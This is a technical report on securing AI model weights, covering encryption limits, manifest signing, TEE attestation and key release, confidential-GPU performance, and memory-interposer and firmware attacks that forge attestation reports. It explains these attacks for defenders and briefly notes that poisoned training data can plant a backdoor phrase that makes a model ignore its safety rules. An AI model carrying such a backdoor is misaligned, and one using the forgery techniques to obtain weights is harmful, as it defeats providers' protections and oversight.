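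After 144,000 encryptions, the bound on the attacker's advantage would have risen to about one in two million. Dworkin separately suggests a far looser limit on total data, 2⁶⁴ blocks per key. AWS calculates on its security blog that an attacker could distinguish the data with 50% probability at that limit, and its own tools keep that probability below 2⁻³² by default.

The last row of the table is less alarming than it looks, because a single encryption of the model gives an attacker an advantage of at most about one in 44 quadrillion. Recovering weights is also much harder than distinguishing ciphertext from noise. A provider that creates a new DEK for every encryption has little reason to worry about any of these limits.

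Services that encrypt billions of small items can exceed the number of encryptions that are safe under one key. AWS avoids this by deriving a new key for each encryption from the main key and a random value. KMS does so whenever it wraps a DEK, so one KEK can safely wrap far more than 2³² DEKs. The AWS Encryption SDK derives a key for each file, and that key can encrypt up to 2⁴⁴ bytes (about 17.6 TB) at the default piece size.

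NIST is revising the 2007 standard partly because of these users. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reported that workshop participants considered the 2³² limit a significant problem, and asked whether to approve ways of deriving keys, a version of GCM with larger blocks, or both. The *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed a wider version, wGCM, that might allow 2⁶⁴ encryptions per key, and announced that the revision would remove tags shorter than 96 bits.

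NIST had not published a draft of the revised text when the comment period closed on July 31, so the 2007 limits still apply. *GCM-SST* (Campagna et al., 2026) argues that those limits are not strict enough. Neither the planned changes nor this criticism affects a model encrypted once under a new DEK with 16-byte tags.

### Tying each chunk to its place

A chunk's tag shows that nobody has altered the chunk, but not where it belongs in the file. An attacker who can write to the storage could swap chunks 7 and 8 along with their nonces and tags. Both chunks would decrypt without an error, and the server would load a scrambled model.

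The associated data can prevent this. When the provider encrypts chunk *i*, it sets

*Aᵢ = (model name, version, i, 29,803)*

The loading software builds the same value from what it expects to find. If chunk 8 is in position 7, the software supplies the number 7, the tag does not match, and decryption fails. Including the total number of chunks in the value lets the software detect a file with chunks missing from the end.

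The version number protects against rollback, in which an attacker replaces a release with an older one that has a known weakness. If both releases use the same DEK, the version in *Aᵢ* makes the old chunks fail to decrypt. If they use different DEKs, the attacker can restore the old *W* as well. Putting the version in the KMS encryption context blocks that attack, because a request to unwrap the DEK for version 3 fails when the stored *W* belongs to version 2.

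These checks work only if the software gets the right version from a source that the attacker cannot change. If it reads the version from a text file in the same storage folder, the attacker can replace that file too.

### How long decryption takes

An encyclopedia article, *Galois/Counter Mode*, cites a measurement by Dai and colleagues of 3.5 processor cycles per byte on Intel chips with built-in AES instructions. Decryption takes the same work as encryption, so a core running at 3 billion cycles a second could decrypt about 860 megabytes a second and would need 39 minutes for the 2 TB model. If the work divided perfectly, 64 cores would need about 36 seconds. These estimates are cautious because the measurement is old and newer processors are faster.

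Reading the file can take longer than decrypting it. Storage that delivers 10 GB a second takes 200 seconds to supply 2 TB, and about 12 cores at the measured speed could decrypt the chunks as they arrive. If the server has cores to spare, encryption adds little to the loading time.

### Signing a manifest of files

Anyone who holds the data encryption key (DEK) can create new chunks with valid authentication tags. In a large service, that includes every server that loads the model. Valid tags therefore don't prove that the weights came from the model provider, and a model published unencrypted has no tags. A digital signature solves both problems because users can verify it with a public key that can't be used to sign.

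In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, announced OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The signing program computes a hash of every file, *hᵢ = Hash(fileᵢ)*, usually with SHA-256. It then writes a manifest *M*, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of file paths and their hashes. It computes the signature *S = Sign(private key, M)* and saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file, leaving the model files unchanged.

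To verify a model, the user's software checks the signature *S* with the public key, recomputes every file's hash and compares the results with the manifest *M*. Signing one manifest prevents an attacker from mixing genuine files from different releases. If the provider signed each file separately, an attacker could pair new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid.

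Software should verify a model before loading it. Files in some model formats, including Python's pickle, can run code as they load, so a malicious file could take over the machine before a later check found the problem. The software should also verify the same bytes it loads. If it verifies the files on disk and then reads them again, an attacker with access to the disk can replace them in between.

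A provider that both encrypts and signs model files has to choose whether to sign the encrypted files or the plaintext. Signing the encrypted files lets a storage system check them without the DEK, but the provider must sign again after every re-encryption. A plaintext signature remains valid whichever DEK the provider uses, although a server must decrypt the files before checking it. The plaintext signature is usually more useful because the authentication tags already detect changes to the encrypted files. The hashes in the manifest do not reveal secret weights, but someone with a stolen copy can use them to confirm that it is genuine.

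### A long-lived key or a ten-minute certificate

OMS does not require a particular kind of key. OpenSSF's model-signing tool uses the same hashes and signature format whether it signs with a plain key pair, a certificate or Sigstore, a free signing service. The tool can also use a key in a PKCS#11 device such as an HSM, according to its documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*.

Traditionally, a company keeps one signing key in an HSM for years and publishes a certificate for it. If someone steals the key, as happened with Microsoft's token-signing key in 2023, the thief can sign in secret for as long as users trust the certificate. Once the certificate is revoked, users cannot tell old genuine signatures from backdated forgeries unless an independent service recorded the time of signing.

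Sigstore replaces the long-lived signing key with a temporary one:

1. The signer's software creates a new key pair.
2. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. An automated build system can use its own identity.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for ten minutes.
4. The software signs the manifest and discards the private key.
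5. Sigstore records the signing in a public log that lets anyone add entries but is designed to expose any attempt to change or delete one.

The certificate has usually expired by the time a user checks the signature, so the user's software checks that the log entry dates from the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. The software must also check who signed the model. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to name the expected identity and identity provider. Without that check, an attacker could sign an altered model with an ordinary email account, and the model would pass verification.

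| | Long-lived key in an HSM | Short-lived certificate and public log |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs | A copy of the key, or control of software that may use it | Control of the signer's login or build system, or of Sigstore's own services |
| Who could notice a forgery | The company, if the HSM made the signature | Anyone who watches the log for the company's identity |
| What users need in advance | The company's certificate or public key | The signer's identity and Sigstore's root certificate |
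| Main burden | Guarding and replacing the key | Protecting accounts and relying on outside services |

Sigstore removes the signing key that someone could steal, but an attacker can use a stolen login to forge signatures instead. Sigstore's advantage is that it records these forgeries in a public log, which helps only if someone at the company watches the log and reacts. The log also shows who signed something and when, which might reveal an unannounced release. OMS supports private Sigstore systems for organizations that want to avoid this.

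A long-lived key is a reasonable choice for a company that already runs HSMs and releases a few models a year, especially if the company also publishes a list of genuine releases. Sigstore suits open-source projects better, because they often have many contributors and nobody to maintain an HSM.

### Signed models in NVIDIA's catalog

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the chipmaker has signed every model it publishes in its online catalog, NGC, since March 2025, and NGC was the first major model hub to do so. NVIDIA signs each version with its private key just before publication, and users verify the signature with NVIDIA's public certificate. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OMS specification, reports that Google's Kaggle is also adopting the format.

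NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* lists the steps for checking a model's signature. Users find out which version of the model their software uses, download the model files, signature and certificate, and run the OpenSSF tool. NVIDIA's serving software automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, but users have to run the signature check themselves, and many probably won't.

In these instructions, the model, signature and certificate all come from NVIDIA's own web service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three with a matching set. Users can reduce this risk by saving the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and rejecting any unexpected change.

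NVIDIA also signs models that other companies trained. Its announcement includes a 131-gigabyte version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files. To confirm that the weights match what Meta released, a user would need a signature or hash from Meta, and neither would match if NVIDIA had converted the weights to another format.

IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to check that the signature belongs to a specific IBM email address. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing setups.

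### What a valid signature leaves unproved

A provider can unknowingly sign a poisoned model. An attacker who adds harmful examples to the training data may be able to create a backdoor, such as a phrase that makes the model ignore its safety rules. The backdoor is already in the weights when the provider hashes and signs them, so every user's signature check succeeds.

Red Hat lists poisoned models and datasets among the attacks that signing helps to prevent, but signing helps only against changes made after the files are signed. Maruseac and colleagues write that OMS lets organizations verify the "trustworthiness" of models, but users still have to decide whether to trust the signer, and may also need to scan or test the model.

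NVIDIA signs its models after training, optimization and packaging, so a model tampered with during those stages would still carry a valid signature. A provider can narrow this gap by signing its datasets and checkpoints as it produces them and verifying each one before the next stage. Signatures also let a company that fine-tunes someone else's model check the base model before building on it. These checks don't detect harmful data that was already in a dataset when someone first signed it.

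*OMS model signature and other attestations*, a GitHub post by ralphbean, distinguishes three kinds of signed statement about a model. An OMS signature covers integrity and authenticity, a provenance statement describes the build process, and a bill of materials lists components such as training datasets and base models. These records help investigators trace a problem, but they are only as accurate as the systems that produce them.

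The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, presents signing as a foundation for trust between model producers and users. OpenSSF has been working with the coalition to extend OMS signatures with details such as training data sources and the hardware used. The June 2025 version did not yet support these details.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is the one the user wanted. An old release with a known flaw still has a genuine signature, and so does a different model from the same company. Users need to check the name and version against a list they trust, as with encrypted chunks. Verifying files on a disk also doesn't prove that a remote server has loaded them, so a customer who sends prompts to a cloud service needs evidence from the server itself about what it is running.

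## Releasing a key only to a machine that proves its state

When a server requests a data encryption key (DEK) from a model provider, it may be running the approved serving software, or an altered copy on a machine whose operator reads everything in memory. Both can present the same account credentials. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) and attestation let the provider tell the two apart before it releases the key.

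### Isolation and measurement

Many AI services that use a TEE run the model in a confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor, the software that manages a server's virtual machines, can't access the key that encrypts the confidential virtual machine's memory. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a TEE also has to disable debugging features, because an operator could otherwise pause the program and inspect it.

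Isolation alone does not show a remote party what is running. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), without attestation an attacker could run the workload unencrypted while claiming it was encrypted, change the code before loading it, or substitute a different program.

Attestation relies on measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and software that the machine loads. As the machine starts, each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the result to a register that software cannot set directly:

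*R′ = Hash(R ‖ h)*

*R* is the register's old value and *h* is the hash of the next component. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so an attacker who changes one component cannot feasibly produce the approved value. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* gives an example from Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's type of TEE, where one register holds the hash of 48 zero bytes followed by the name of the account role assigned to the server.

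*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation: the chip, its firmware, the operating system kernel, and the programs that run on top. A model provider needs all four because the software that decrypts the weights runs at the fourth level, above the kernel.

### The exchange, message by message

The details vary between products, but a complete exchange works like this:

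1. The server starts a TEE from the approved image, and the hardware records the measurements.
2. The software in the TEE creates a one-time key pair and keeps the private key in the TEE's memory.
3. The key broker sends a nonce, here a random number that it has never sent before.
4. The software computes *D = Hash(nonce ‖ public key)* and asks the processor for a report that includes *D*. It also gives the nonce to the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, and collects a second report.
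5. The hardware signs each report with a private key that the operator cannot read.
6. The server sends the broker both reports, their certificates, the public key and the wrapped DEK.
7. The broker, or a verifier working for it, checks the signatures and compares the measurements with reference values, which are the measurements of approved versions.
8. If the results satisfy the release policy, the key management service (KMS) unwraps the DEK, and the broker sends back *E = Enc(public key, DEK)*.
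9. The software in the TEE decrypts *E* with the private key, fetches the encrypted weights from ordinary storage and decrypts them in protected memory.

The TEE reaches the network through the host, so the operator's software usually carries these messages. The operator can block a message but cannot read the DEK, and changing the report would invalidate its signature.

| Part of the evidence | Attack it prevents |
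|---|---|
| Nonce | Reusing a report made before an attacker corrupted the machine |
| Signature and certificates | Imitating a TEE in ordinary software |
| Revocation status | Using a signing key that the chip maker has withdrawn |
| Firmware version | Running firmware with a known flaw |
| Software measurements | Altering or replacing the serving software |
| Debug status | Reading the TEE's memory with a debugger |
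| One-time public key | Forwarding a genuine report but collecting the DEK elsewhere |
| GPU report | Sending weights to a fake GPU, or to one with its protection switched off |

The whole defense fails if someone extracts a chip's signing key by physical attack, because they can then sign any report they like.

Attestation takes little time. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.16 seconds for a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H200 GPU. The verifier ran on the same server, so a remote one would take somewhat longer. A server normally attests once, when it starts.

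### A release policy and three requests

A policy for the third version of a model might look like this in pseudocode:

```
release the DEK for model M, version 3, only if:

  CPU report
    signature leads to the chip maker's root certificate
    no certificate in the chain has been revoked
    nonce is one this broker sent in the last 60 seconds, unused
    D = Hash(nonce, public_key)
    debug = off
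    firmware_version >= minimum_firmware
    software_hash is in approved_images

  GPU report
    signature leads to the GPU maker's root certificate
    nonce matches
    confidential_mode = on, debug = off
    firmware_hashes are in approved_gpu_firmware

if every line is true:  send Encrypt(public_key, DEK)
otherwise:              send nothing, and log the request
```

Three requests produce these results:

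| Check | Honest request | Replayed report | Modified image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and revocation | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Nonce and *D* | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Debug and firmware | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Software hash | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| Result | DEK sent | Refused | Refused |

In the replay, an attacker records a valid report on Monday and sends it again on Tuesday. The broker has since issued a new nonce, so Monday's *D* no longer matches. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains that replay is dangerous because the old report describes the machine as it was before the attacker corrupted it. If the broker skipped the nonce check, it would encrypt the DEK to Monday's public key. This would usually be harmless because the private key disappears when the TEE shuts down, but an attacker who had since broken into a TEE that was still running could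 use that key to decrypt the DEK.

In the third request, the operator has added a few lines of code to the serving software to upload the decrypted weights. This changes the image's hash, and the operator cannot write the approved hash into the report without breaking the signature. If the operator instead ran the genuine image and forwarded its report with their own public key substituted, the key would not match *D*, and the broker would refuse that request too.

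### Four implementations

Amazon's KMS verifies the enclave's state itself. The Nitro hypervisor signs a document containing the enclave's measurements, and the key policy lists the required values. The example policy in AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* allows decryption only when the hash of the enclave image matches, and denies a request that has no valid document. KMS encrypts its reply with the public key in the document, so the server that relays the reply receives only ciphertext.

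A policy can also require a particular account role, server or image-signing certificate. In September 2025, AWS (2025) extended attestation from enclaves to whole virtual machines, including those with GPUs and AI chips.

Azure's secure key release exports the stored key itself. Microsoft's attestation service checks evidence from the trusted execution environment (TEE) and issues a signed token, which Key Vault compares with the policy attached to the key. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, the service then exports the key encrypted under the TEE's public RSA key, which is specified in the token. Microsoft requires the exported key to be HSM-backed and marked exportable.

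This gives the TEE more power than Amazon's method does. A TEE that receives a key encryption key (KEK) can unwrap every DEK under it without contacting the key service again, and the service's log will not record those later uses. A provider on Azure can limit the damage by using a separate KEK for each release.

The sample policy in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* requires only that the machine be an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine and that it meet Azure's standard for confidential virtual machines. Neither condition identifies the serving software, so a model provider would need to add conditions that do.

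Google's Confidential Space runs a customer's container on a virtual machine image that Google maintains. Google's attestation service issues a token, which the workload exchanges for credentials to call a KMS. The DEK then arrives over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The conditions in Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* include a check on the command that starts the container. This check prevents an operator from launching the approved container with different instructions.

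Confidential Containers is an open-source project that brings TEEs to Kubernetes, a system many companies use to run containers across many servers. It puts each group of containers in its own small confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's 2026 reference designs use the project's key broker, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the process. An agent in the virtual machine sends evidence to the broker, which passes it to an attestation service. A separate service supplies the reference values. If the evidence passes, the broker gives the agent a token, which the agent uses to request the model key.

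| | Who checks the evidence | What the TEE receives |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS with Nitro Enclaves | AWS KMS | The DEK, encrypted to a one-time public key |
| Azure secure key release | Microsoft's attestation service, then Key Vault | The stored key itself, encrypted to the TEE's public key |
| Google Confidential Space | Google's attestation service, then an access policy | Credentials to call a KMS |
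| Confidential Containers | An attestation service chosen by whoever runs the broker | A key or other secret, over a secure channel |

Confidential Containers is the only one of the four designed not to depend on a particular cloud company, which suits a provider that does not want the company hosting its model to also check the evidence. The provider or a partner then has to run the broker and maintain the reference values. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the platform operator helps to register those values. But the design treats the operator's host software as untrusted, so the model provider should approve every value itself. Otherwise, the operator could add a value that authorizes a modified image.

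NVIDIA also has a version of the design for ordinary virtual machines, in which the model provider builds the whole image and puts the model key in an on-premises KMS. In both versions, the verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features and revoked certificates.

Some systems use no broker. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test of TDX and H100 GPUs on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS, describes a virtual machine that creates its own disk key and uses a virtual TPM to seal the key to the machine's measurements. The machine can restart without a network connection, but nobody outside it can revoke its access to the key.

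### Extending protection from the CPU to the GPU

Data travels between the CPU and the GPU over a connection that the host can observe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect this data with a GPU that has its own security features.

If only the GPU has a TEE, it obtains the key and decrypts the weights. Programs on the CPU pass along ciphertext they cannot decrypt, so they don't need a TEE. If both the CPU and GPU have TEEs, they first agree on session keys. Software in the CPU's TEE decrypts the weights with the DEK, encrypts them again with a session key, and places them in a buffer that the host can access. The GPU then decrypts them into its private memory. The weights therefore exist in plaintext in both TEEs, and the provider also has to verify the software on the CPU.

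NVIDIA's confidential GPUs use two TEEs. Intel (2026) explains that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE, because the CPU's TEE establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data sent to it.

CENSUS found that the GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware and settings but not the driver, the program on the CPU that controls the GPU. A malicious driver could interfere with the creation of the session keys while the GPU still returned a valid report. The CPU's report closes this gap if its measurements include the driver.

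The verifier must also check that the CPU and GPU reports come from the same server. CENSUS did this by putting a hash of the server's certificate in the CPU report, then accepting GPU evidence only over a connection that used the same certificate. During that test in April 2025, Intel's combined check of both chips did not work on Google Cloud. By June 2026, Intel supported it for on-premises machines and some clouds, with up to eight GPUs in one request.

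Intel's service does that check by verifying the CPU report and forwarding the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, and a server that needs a token cannot obtain its DEK. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, but that verifier still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and revocation status.

A GPU without these features can still be attached to a confidential virtual machine, but data then crosses the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach "is not airtight".

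### Measured cost

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance. But in the measurements in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, throughput (tokens produced per second) fell by an average of 3.9% across 14 settings, and only two settings lost 2% or less.

Results from other tests vary far more. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same server with protection on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor that benefits from low figures, but they also published unfavorable ones. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a rented Google Cloud machine for Mozilla's Anonym. Schambach and colleagues, mostly from TU Dresden and the security company Scontain, tested an H200. All four tests used Intel TDX on the CPU.

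| Test | GPU | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, prompts and replies of 1,024 tokens | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, prompts of 8,192 tokens, replies of 1,024 | 1.0–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), prompts of 1,024 tokens, replies of 2,048 | 1.5% on four, 2.8–3.6% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software | 34–39% |
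| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, prompts and replies of 128 tokens | About 26–39% |

The table converts two of these results to make them comparable. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the slower, confidential speed, and the table restates them relative to normal speed. Schambach and colleagues report 35.0–62.8%. They probably also divided by the confidential speed, since the time between tokens rose by a similar 35.2–73.9%, and the table converts their figures on that assumption.

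Most of the difference comes from how often the CPU has to send commands to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each command takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. When they ran a 9-billion-weight model with vLLM, a popular serving program, each step that produced new tokens needed about 185 commands:

*185 × 12.3 μs ≈ 2.3 ms*

That matched the measured increase, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds per step. A large model spends longer on each step, so the same delay matters less. Serving software can also bundle many commands into one, which reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times in a synthetic test.

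The 34–39% loss arose instead because, with protection on, the GPU had to wait while the serving program copied each new token back to the CPU. Normally, the GPU starts its next step during the copy. Software changes that restored this overlap reduced the median loss to about 1% in a test with a 72-billion-weight model on one GPU. NVIDIA's own test used similar changes.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured losses of 4–8% on an H100, and the losses shrank as batches and inputs grew. Together, the tests make losses of a few percent plausible for a large model on recent GPUs with tuned software. A company serving a small model with standard software could lose a third of its capacity, so it should test its own workload before buying hardware.

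The slowdown is larger for loading and training. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to a GPU at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second with protection on, compared with 51.6 without it. Copying 150 gigabytes of weights to one GPU would take 15 to 43 seconds instead of about three. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower, which a provider might accept so that no unencrypted checkpoint ever exists outside a TEE.

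### Debug mode and missing checks

Developers need to see inside a TEE while they write its software, so most systems offer a debug mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug-mode enclave can decrypt the weights, someone can probably decrypt them outside the TEE.

According to AWS, the measurements from a debug-mode enclave are all zeros, so they cannot match a real image hash. But Anjuna, which sells software for TEEs, says in *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* that the registers for the account role and server ID keep their real values. If Anjuna is right, a policy that checks only the role would release a key to a debug enclave. Requiring the image hash prevents this whichever company is right.

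NCC Group (2025), a security company that audited Confidential Space, found a similar risk. Production images carry labels such as "STABLE". If a customer's access rule for AWS resources does not check for that label, a debug image could gain access to them. Google documents the check, but NCC Group thought readers might not realize how important it is.

A correct attestation rule doesn't protect a key if another rule allows decryption without attestation. The default policy for an AWS key lets the account's administrators grant permission to decrypt without requiring a check of the enclave's measurements. They can still do this after the provider adds a rule for the enclave, so the provider also has to narrow the default rule.

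The verifier can also be flawed. If a key service checks signatures incorrectly, an attacker can replace the enclave and still pass attestation. During its test, CENSUS found and reported a bug in Intel's attestation service. It advises customers to check the token's signature and compare its contents with the original report, because otherwise they are trusting the service instead of the hardware. Intel can also derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key, so in principle it could certify false evidence, though CENSUS considers that unlikely.

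### Hashes that nobody can reproduce

A matching software hash shows that the TEE started the expected file, but not what the file does. The customer cannot be sure that a serving image built by the model provider does not copy prompts, and the model provider cannot be sure that one built by the infrastructure operator does not copy weights. Publishing the source code helps only if people can confirm that the image was built from that code.

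With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. One party publishes the image, and the others build their own and compare hashes. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging, because a timestamp or a slightly different compiler version is enough to change the hash. Where this is impractical, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code, or relying on an image that an outside group has built and checked.

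The layers beneath the serving software raise the same problem. CENSUS rebuilt the Intel program that signs TDX reports and obtained the expected hash, but found no way to do the same for the TDX module, which isolates the virtual machines. Google provided a way to check that it had signed the virtual machine's firmware, but did not provide the source code. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that, in the company's newer method for whole virtual machines, the two registers for Amazon's early startup code always hold constant values so that AWS can update the code safely. Customers therefore cannot use those registers to detect a change to the code. At these layers, attestation reduces the number of parties that a model provider has to trust, but the provider must still trust the chip maker and often the cloud company.

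### Changes after startup

Measurements mostly describe the machine as it started. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* notes that software changes made after launch affect the measurements only after a restart, and only if they persist. An attacker who exploits a bug in the running software can read the weights while the server continues to produce valid reports. Images with few components reduce this risk because they contain less code that could have bugs.

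Legitimate administrative tools can also give access to a confidential virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a session in one, with full control over it. Their system measures each application separately, gives keys only to the approved application, and disables memory dumps. This added about 0.015 seconds to attestation and had no measurable effect on the model's speed. NVIDIA's design also measures the rules for the container system, so a model provider can refuse to release a key unless those rules forbid such sessions.

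### Old images that still have permission

Suppose a provider approves version 1 of its serving image, then finds a flaw that lets an attacker take control through a malformed request. It releases version 2 and adds the new hash to the policy, but forgets to remove the old one. Anyone who controls a host can start version 1 in a genuine TEE, have the DEK released to it through a valid exchange, and use the flaw to read the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Old images are easy to keep because their contents are normally public.

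The remedy is to remove the old hash as soon as the last server has moved to the new version, or immediately if the flaw is serious. This is easy to forget when the policy lists hashes for dozens of images. AWS lets a policy accept any image signed with a particular certificate, so the policy doesn't need updating for every release. But old images have valid signatures too, so a provider that relies on the certificate alone can block a vulnerable version only by changing certificates and re-signing the current images.

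Google labels its Confidential Space images by their support status and recommends checking the label instead of a fixed version number. When Google withdraws the "STABLE" label from an old image, policies that require the label automatically stop accepting that image. The label covers only Google's part of the system, so the provider still has to remove old versions of its own container.

Removing a hash, like disabling a KEK, does not stop an attacker who has already copied the DEK, so the provider must also encrypt the model under a new DEK.

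## Physical attacks that forge a machine's proof

A key broker relies on an attestation report because a chip signed it. Anyone who extracts a chip's private signing key can forge a report that passes every check in the release policy. The forged report would contain the approved software hash, the latest firmware version, the broker's nonce and the thief's own public key. A correctly working broker would then encrypt the data encryption key (DEK) to that public key, send it to the thief and log an ordinary release.

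If the policy accepts any genuine processor of the right type, the thief can use a key from a second-hand server rather than one from the machine that normally runs the model. The thief also needs the encrypted weights, the wrapped DEK and any account credentials the broker requires.

### Tapping the memory bus

A TEE encrypts data before the processor sends it to memory modules, which sit in slots on the server's main board. In several attacks since 2025, researchers placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot. An interposer can interfere with the encrypted traffic or expose it to a recorder.

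Recordings are useful because of how server processors encrypt memory. In simplified form:

*C = Enc(K, a, P)*

*K* is the memory key, *a* is the address and *P* is the data. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer cannot decrypt *C*, but can recognize a value that has appeared at that address before and build a dictionary of ciphertexts whose plaintext is known.

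WireTap, a 2025 attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used such a dictionary against SGX, an older Intel TEE, on servers with DDR4 memory. Intel (2025) acknowledged that an attacker could use the method to reach SGX attestation keys. Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, put the cost of the interposers for WireTap and another attack, Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000.

Battering RAM uses a hardware module that redirects memory addresses instead of recording traffic. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the attack, and KU Leuven says the module costs less than 50 euros. The team used it to read and write memory that SGX was protecting. On AMD's SEV-SNP, according to Keysight, a virtual machine with a backdoor passed attestation as genuine. Processor makers had already added a startup check against an earlier attack of this type, but the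 module behaves normally until startup is over.

The WireTap researchers then extended their method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their setup for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, where earlier work had cited about $170,000. They controlled the server's operating system and recorded memory traffic while Intel's own software produced a signature. A signature of this type depends on the private key *d* and a random number *k* that the signer chooses afresh each time:

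*s = (h + r·d) / k*

Here *h* is the hash of the signed message, *r* and *s* make up the public signature, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. Anyone who learns *k* for one signature can solve for *d*. The researchers worked out *k* by matching encrypted values in memory, so they needed only one signature.

The key the researchers recovered certifies the keys that sign the chip's reports. With it, they could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. The server they took it from had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a policy that required the latest firmware would have accepted the forged reports.

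The team also passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking a GPU's security. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own, and ran a language model application with no TEE protection. A provider can normally detect this by tying the CPU and GPU reports to the same server, as CENSUS did in its test, but that check works only if the CPU report isn't forged.

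On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted a program's signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine. Those keys could not sign AMD's attestation reports. The result still matters to a model provider because a genuine TEE on a tapped machine can leak secrets even if nobody forges a report.

### Getting a genuine chip to sign a false report

An attacker can also change what the chip signs without extracting the signing key. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 of parts to build an interposer that drops selected writes to DDR5 memory. The old contents stay in place and still decrypt correctly, and the processor cannot detect that they are out of date.

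On Intel TDX, the team started its own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with one from a legitimate workload. The processor then signed a valid report that described the legitimate workload instead of the software that was running. An operator could use this method to get a DEK released to serving software that copies the weights elsewhere.

An optional TDX mode with stronger integrity checks would stop the team from reading another virtual machine's memory or switching it into debug mode, but it would not prevent the false measurement, which matters most for key release.

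In 2026, researchers also forged AMD reports without an interposer. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. AMD derives the signing key for each firmware version from a secret root seed by repeated hashing:

*Sᵥ₋₁ = Hash(Sᵥ)*

Someone who breaks into one firmware version can calculate the keys for older versions but not for newer ones. Shen and Qin, however, extracted the root seed, from which they could calculate the key for every version, so raising the minimum firmware version in a release policy doesn't stop the attack. The attack requires full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware, but an attacker can obtain both remotely through a server's management interface.

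Mior, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in November 2026, works on a newer AMD chip. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), it disrupts the setup of SEV-SNP's protections as the server starts. The researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and AMD's hardware signed the result. In another test, they read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts.

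Mior requires control of the hypervisor, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) and an attached device such as a graphics card. The team tested one Zen 5 chip and thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be affected. AMD lists a firmware fix dated August 12 and planned to send server makers the matching platform update in December. Once servers have the fix, a provider can require the new version before releasing a key.

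| Attack | TEE and hardware | What the attacker needs | Main result for key release |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Interposer and recording equipment | Exposes attestation keys |
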